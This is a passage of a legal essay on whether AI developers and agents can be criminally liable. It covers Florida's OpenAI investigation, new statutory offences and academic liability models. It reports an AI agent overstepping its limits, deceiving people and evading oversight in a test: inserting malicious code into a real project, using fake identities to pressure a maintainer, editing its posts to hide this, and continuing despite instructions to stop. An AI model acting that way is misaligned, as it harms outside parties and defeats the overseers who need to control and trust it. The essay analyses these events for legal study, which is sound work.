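The case is stronger if an employee reads a conversation like Chail's, believes that the user will attack, and still approves an update that makes the chatbot more supportive of him. The employee then believes that a specific crime will happen and has done something to encourage it. If the employee merely leaves the account running, the prosecution must also prove that the employee had a duty to act, because the Act does not otherwise count a failure to act.

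### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are testing how far American complicity law goes. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five others at Florida State University. A year later, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had consulted ChatGPT about which gun and ammunition to use and when to find the most people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention, according to Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

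Uthmeier has described ChatGPT's answers as significant advice. OpenAI has replied that the chatbot is "not responsible" for the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier is investigating OpenAI on a theory of complicity. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that is "committed or attempted" is as guilty as the person who carries it out, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Uthmeier says that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. But ChatGPT is not a person, and his claim does not establish that OpenAI is guilty. A company is usually held liable for a crime that one of its people committed, so prosecutors would need to find someone at OpenAI with the necessary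 intent. Uthmeier called this "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

The subpoenas suggest prosecutors are looking for such a person. They demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of the employees who work on ChatGPT. These documents might show that OpenAI knew about the danger and did too little. Under the reasoning in *Lauria* and the FedEx case, that would still not amount to wanting to help a murderer.

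A homicide charge that requires only recklessness might have a better chance. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford after three people died in a Pinto fire, alleging that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted, as Just Security recounts. The charge also requires a death. If Ikner's gun had jammed, prosecutors could not have charged OpenAI with attempted reckless homicide, because an attempt requires intent.

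Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to cover the murders of two University of South Florida students. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. The investigation was still under way in September 2026. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In late September, Uthmeier made a new filing in the suit to try to block OpenAI's development work, according to Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

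Warnings to AI companies are also accumulating. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in December 2026. They asked the companies to block advice that could facilitate shootings, have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms, and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. A company that ignores such a letter will find it harder to say later that it was unaware of the risk, although FedEx had also received warnings.

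### The free-speech defence

American developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots tell users. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Many of Sarai's replies came days or weeks before the attack, so they might not meet the imminence requirement. Telling someone when a student union is busiest is not advocacy.

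Courts usually hold that the First Amendment does not protect soliciting or deliberately assisting a specific crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration because it read the ban as covering only intentional solicitation and assistance. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed the relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help murderers.

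Both decisions depend on intent, so they help prosecutors much more against a developer who wanted the crime to happen than against one who only knew that the chatbot might encourage it.

Another answer is that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, because no person chose the words. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But in a criminal case this argument could weaken the prosecution's case, because if nobody at the company chose the words, it is harder to prove that anyone there used them to encourage a crime.

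### New offences for AI companies

Legislators have responded in different ways to the difficulty of proving a developer's intent. Texas still requires proof of intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. No crime has to follow, so the state could act before a chatbot had persuaded anyone. But the penalties are civil, and the ban does not cover a company whose chatbot encourages crime by accident. Replika's maker would not be liable under the act unless someone had designed the chatbot to produce replies like Sarai's.

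Britain's House of Lords went much further on 18 March 2026, when it approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children, it also covered pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

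In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, described these as "strict offences". Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the developer intended the harm or was reckless, or that the user committed a crime. A company might therefore have been prosecuted for a failure it had tried hard to prevent, although the amendments would also have required companies to assess and address the risks before release.

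The government preferred regulation. According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the Lords voted by 83 to 64 on the same day to give ministers a power to amend the Online Safety Act. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the chatbot offences, complained that this let ministers decide whether to cover chatbots at all. The Commons did not accept her amendments, and on 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on them. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but in June RPC still described the offences as a proposal that posed no immediate risk to developers.

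Florida's proposal, which Uthmeier announced on 8 September 2026, would make companies criminally liable when their AI systems participate in a crime. It would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with practical control over its training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. Uthmeier's office did not release a full text or specify how much knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

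This omission matters more than the list of penalties. If the final bill requires purpose, it will add little to existing complicity law. If it requires no guilty mind, a company could be guilty because its chatbot answered an innocent-looking question from someone who turned out to be a murderer. Uthmeier told reporters that his office was looking at how aware and how involved executives were, which suggests that he may settle for a standard between the two.

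The phrase "participates in a crime" also suggests that somebody must commit a crime, or perhaps attempt one. The law might then not cover a chatbot that urged a murder but failed to persuade the user. Legislators have time to decide whether it should, since the next regular session starts in March 2027, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

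### Instigation in international law

International criminal law generally does require a crime to follow. Coco notes that instigation, which covers urging or persuading someone to commit an international crime, is punishable only if that person goes on to commit or attempt it. If an officer deliberately set up a chatbot to persuade a soldier to shoot prisoners and the soldier refused, the officer would not be guilty of instigation, although the same conduct could be solicitation under the Model Penal Code.

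The exception is direct and public incitement to genocide, which is a crime even if nobody acts on it. An official who used an AI system to post calls for genocide on social media might be guilty of it, but only if the official intended to destroy a protected group. A private conversation between a chatbot and one user is hard to describe as "public". The answer is less clear if the same chatbot urged genocide on a million users in separate conversations, because each conversation would be private but together they would reach as many people as a broadcast.

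## Can anyone be guilty when an AI agent attempts a crime that no human intended?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In one run, it tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

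AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

If a human hacker had done the same, prosecutors would have a plausible case of attempted computer crime. Submitting the code goes well past preparation, and the maintainer's refusal would be no defence. With an AI agent, it is hard to find anyone who had the intent that an attempt requires.

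### Who intended the attack?

AISI's researchers wanted the agent to attack a simulated network. They had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed the agent internet access so that it could download tools. They did not tell it to avoid deceiving real people, because they had not thought this necessary. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable. This may show a lack of care, but carelessness is not enough for a criminal attempt. Anthropic's staff were even further removed from the attack.

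The agent's own conduct looks more purposeful, but in its reasoning it described the people it targeted as simulated. Attempt law judges defendants on the facts as they believed them to be, so a man who shoots at his enemy believing he is shooting at a wax dummy has not attempted murder.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to see how much this reasoning mattered. They edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they separately asked the model about the attack, it usually answered that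 the attack would harm a real person.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such tools too.

If a human defendant had given those answers, a jury might well decide that he knew his victim was real and was making excuses. The inference is weaker for the model because its answers came from separate questioning, not from the attack, and a crime requires the guilty mind and the act to occur at the same time. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that it is unclear how to verify a model's account of its own reasoning.

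Even if an AI agent's attack succeeds, a human is not necessarily guilty of a crime. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Hacking offences usually require a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and the testers did not know that Claude was accessing real systems.

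### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) is the best-known attempt to solve this problem, though it long predates today's agents. It proposes three models of liability.

#### Perpetration via another

This model treats the AI as the innocent agent of the programmer or user behind it. One of Hallevy's examples is a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night.

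The model works well for unfinished crimes. If the sprinklers put the fire out before it damages anything, the programmer is still guilty of attempted arson. But the model requires a human who wants the crime to happen, so it cannot apply to AISI's test.

#### Natural and probable consequence

Here the programmer or user did not intend the AI's offence but should have foreseen it. Hallevy imagines an autopilot that protects its mission by killing the human pilot when he tries to turn back. If its programmers should have foreseen this, they could be guilty of a homicide offence based on negligence.

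If the pilot survives, that charge disappears, and negligence cannot support a charge of attempt in its place.

Hallevy has a stricter rule for people who were already planning a different crime. If programmers send a robot to rob a bank and it kills a guard, they are liable for the killing as if they had intended it. This resembles a traditional rule of complicity, under which someone who joins one crime is also liable for a further crime that predictably follows. If the guard survived, the traditional rule could sometimes make a robber liable for attempted murder, but only because his partner had tried to kill. When the partner is a robot, the prosecution would first have to show that a robot can intend a death.

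Courts and legislatures have also become less willing to apply the rule to human partners. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a partner's further crime is evidence of intent but not a substitute for it. California abolished its version of the rule for murder in 2018 and for attempted murder in 2021. In any case, AISI's researchers were not planning any crime.

#### Direct liability

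Hallevy's boldest proposal is to convict the AI itself. He defines knowledge as receiving and understanding factual information, which he thinks a machine can do by analysing data from cameras or other sensors. He treats intent as having a purpose that something will happen, and argues that a machine can have a purpose and act to achieve it. Most crimes do not require an emotion such as hatred or jealousy, so a machine's lack of feelings would rarely matter. If an AI meets every element of an offence, he sees "no reason to prevent imposition of criminal liability".

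This is the only one of the three models under which the AISI incident could count as an attempted crime. A court could also apply the Model Penal Code's abandonment defence, which does not protect someone who stops because the crime has become too difficult. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. When it stopped before doing so, it mainly cited practical barriers. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, mainly cited the harm the attack would cause or the fact that it was outside its task, which is closer to a genuine change of mind.

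But Hallevy's definition of intent doesn't require the defendant to understand that an act is wrong and choose it anyway, which many people think is what makes intent blameworthy. A chess program has a purpose in his sense, since it selects moves in order to win.

It is also unclear who the defendant would be. Hallevy suggests deleting an AI as the equivalent of execution, or taking it out of service as the equivalent of prison. Only nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions. If the defendant is a single run, it ended when AISI shut the test down, whereas punishing the model would stop thousands of other copies that had done nothing wrong.

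### Abbott and Sarch's case against punishing AI

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take Hallevy's proposal seriously but reject it. They focus on "Hard AI Crimes", in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable human has acted with criminal culpability. They think such cases will be rare, because investigators can trace most AI crimes to someone who misused the system. Sometimes, however, too many people have contributed to a system for tracing to be practical, or each person's mistake is too small to deserve punishment.

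One of their examples is a program that buys necessities for college dorms. Nobody expects it to buy drugs, but it learns from its users that "necessities" can have a broad meaning, and it orders Ecstasy. If the seller cancels the order, the program has done what would be attempted drug possession if a student did it, but no human has attempted the crime.

Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing the program could have benefits. It might deter developers and owners who do not want to lose a valuable system, and it would publicly condemn the conduct. The obvious objection is that a program has no guilty mind. They offer three replies:

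- The law could attribute a human's mental state to the AI, much as respondeat superior attributes an employee's to a company.
- Legislators could create strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind.
- Courts could find a purpose in the AI's behaviour if it steers toward an outcome and adjusts its actions to make that outcome more likely.

These replies are less useful for attempts. In the Ecstasy example, no human had a guilty mind that could be attributed to the program. Strict liability does not help either, because an attempt requires intent even where the completed crime does not. The remaining reply, the argument from behaviour, resembles Hallevy's and is open to the same objection about chess programs.

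Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not conceptually impossible, but they think the drawbacks are too great. The punishment could harm innocent people who own or depend on the system. Treating AI as a criminal could also encourage claims that it deserves legal rights, and could weaken the message that a conviction sends about human wrongdoers.

They would instead make modest changes to the criminal law for humans and perhaps expand civil liability. New negligence offences could cover people who carelessly design, test or operate AI systems. The law could also require a designated person to take responsibility for a system and punish that person for failing in their duties. Whether such offences would cover the cancelled Ecstasy order depends on how legislators write them. An offence of negligently causing an AI to obtain drugs would not apply, but an offence of releasing a shopping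 agent without proper testing could.

### Deterring machines without blaming them

Nerantzi and Sartor, in *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), accept that an AI cannot meaningfully be blamed but argue that it can still be deterred. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. If the agent weighs gains against losses, it may respond to a sanction more reliably than a human criminal, who may be angry, drunk or sure of not being caught. They therefore propose a system of deterrence for AI outside the criminal law.

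Such a system should penalize failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose a successful manipulation is worth 100 to the agent, the penalty is 150, and the chance of detection is one half. If the penalty applies only to successful manipulation, the expected penalty for each success is 75, so trying is worthwhile however low the odds. If it also applies to failures, the agent expects to lose 75 every time it tries, so trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%.

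Real agents may not make this calculation. Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit instruction to stop, and a distant penalty might influence it even less. Designers could build the penalty into training, but an agent might then learn to behave only when it suspects a test. Later Anthropic models attacked less often, but they also recognized more often that the researchers were testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that this was why they attacked less.

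A more basic objection is that this should not be called punishment. Criminal punishment condemns offenders for what they did, and a program that cannot understand condemnation can at most be corrected. Nerantzi and Sartor largely avoid this objection by keeping their proposal separate from criminal law. But their system would then not make anyone guilty of an attempt, and it would leave open what the law should do with the people who released the agent.

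### Changing what counts as intent

The law could also keep its existing offences and change how courts find intent. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described what a person was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Criminal courts also infer intent from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds of their own.

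Gervais and Nay would therefore ask when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person or deciding whether it is conscious. They would attribute its conduct to the humans or companies behind it.

On this view, a court could treat the attack on the maintainer as intentional because of the fake identities, the edited posts and the agent's persistence. But attributing that intent to AISI would make the institute guilty of attempting something that none of its staff wanted. A contract can fairly bind someone to an outcome they did not want, because the other side relied on it, but a conviction for attempt condemns the defendant for trying to commit a crime. In their own, narrower recommendations for criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour targeted offences of recklessness and endangerment.

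The functional view would change conspiracy even more, because software can easily produce the outward signs of an agreement. In AISI's test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. If behaviour is enough, this begins to look like a conspiracy, even though no human agreed to anything. Asil and Wollmann's argument about pricing software has a similar implication, but in their case a human manager accepted the deal.

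Ayres and Balkin take the opposite view of AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they write that AI programs "are like agents that lack intentions" but create risks of harm. They do not think companies should escape liability by replacing people with such programs. The law can ascribe an intention to the program or use an objective standard, such as reasonable care by the people who designed and deployed it.

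Courts could preserve attempt and conspiracy in form by ascribing intent to AI agents. A court might presume that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, but the court would then convict for risks that a human defendant could say he never intended. A standard of reasonable care would replace both offences, because it makes no sense to ask whether someone reasonably attempted a burglary or carelessly agreed to one. The court would have to ask whether releasing the agent was too dangerous, as it would for an endangerment offence.

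### When an AI agent hires people

Some crimes still require a person to do something physical. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers an AI agent that hires people to do parts of a crime without telling them what the work is for. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out what a rival company will launch next spring, expecting it to read trade magazines. The agent pays a designer to make a fake staff badge and a courier to use it to collect a folder from the rival's office. A guard stops the courier at the door.

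If the courier believes that the folder belongs to his client, he is an innocent agent. Normally, whoever sent him would then be guilty instead. But here the sender is software and the manager wanted only lawful research, so perhaps nobody is guilty of attempted theft or burglary.

If the courier realizes that he is stealing and goes ahead, he is guilty of an attempt in his own right, even though his client is a machine. The case is harder if he is only suspicious, perhaps because the client is paying ten times the usual rate and has told him not to ask questions. Suspicion alone is not intent, but courts can sometimes treat a deliberate refusal to learn the truth as knowledge.

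If the designer guesses the plan and makes the badge anyway, section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 can apply even if the agent cancels the job before anyone goes to the office. The section covers a designer who believes that the theft will happen and that the badge will assist it. Krook claims that helpers are immune if the crime is abandoned, but cites a report from 2006, when that was broadly true in England for people who merely assisted. The courier's innocence does not necessarily protect the designer, because the prosecution can rely on the designer's own dishonesty.

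American law is less clear. The Model Penal Code treats some failed efforts to help as attempts, but it refers to helping "another person" commit a crime. A designer who thinks the client is human could be guilty on the facts as he believes them to be. A designer who knows that the client is an AI agent and that the courier is innocent has a better defence.

Conspiracy law has a similar weakness. If the designer and a knowing courier agree with each other to steal the folder, they are conspirators. If each deals only with the agent, neither has agreed with another human, and even the unilateral rule covers only someone who thought the agent was a person. When an agent gives each worker one small task, prosecutors may therefore find that several people knew a little about the plan but none knew enough to be convicted. Requiring hiring platforms to record who is behind each agent would help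 investigators find the manager, but it would not prove that he intended a theft.

### Punishing the risk

Existing offences of recklessness and negligence can cover some of these cases once an agent has hurt someone. If an agent kills a patient by tampering with a hospital's computers, its operator may be guilty of manslaughter for ignoring an obvious danger. If a nurse notices the tampering in time to save the patient, the operator was just as reckless but is guilty of neither manslaughter nor attempted manslaughter. Before harm occurs, a careless operator is usually guilty only if creating the risk is itself an offence.

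The Model Penal Code already makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. This offence could cover the hospital operator, especially if the agent had tampered with medical equipment in earlier tests. It would not cover AISI's incident, because malicious code in a software project does not necessarily endanger anyone's life.

Section 3ZA of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to what happened there. It covers unauthorized acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, including damage to the economy or national security, and recklessness about the damage is enough. But the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorized, so the section works better against a reckless hacker than against someone who releases an agent without expecting it to hack anyone.

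A new offence could punish the act of releasing an agent. It might apply to someone who gives an agent access to the internet or to payments, knowing of a substantial risk that it will commit serious crimes, and fails to take reasonable precautions. The prosecution would not have to prove that the agent intended a crime or completed one. Florida's proposal to punish companies whose AI systems participate in a crime may not go this far, because it could still require somebody to commit a crime.

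A risk offence would need clear standards. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, a 2024 article in the *Oslo Law Review*, identifies predictability and the lack of clear standards of care as major obstacles to negligence liability for AI. The same problems would affect a risk offence. Almost any capable agent might commit a crime somewhere, so a law against creating any such risk would effectively ban them. Legislators could instead require specific precautions, such as live monitoring or limits on internet access, and reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly ignore them.

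They would also have to decide how to treat safety testing. AISI removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it published its account of the attack a week after discovering it. If its staff had faced prison for creating the risk, they would have had a strong reason to disclose less. An exception for authorized tests, or protection for people who report incidents promptly, would reduce that incentive without excusing a company that releases the same agent to the public.
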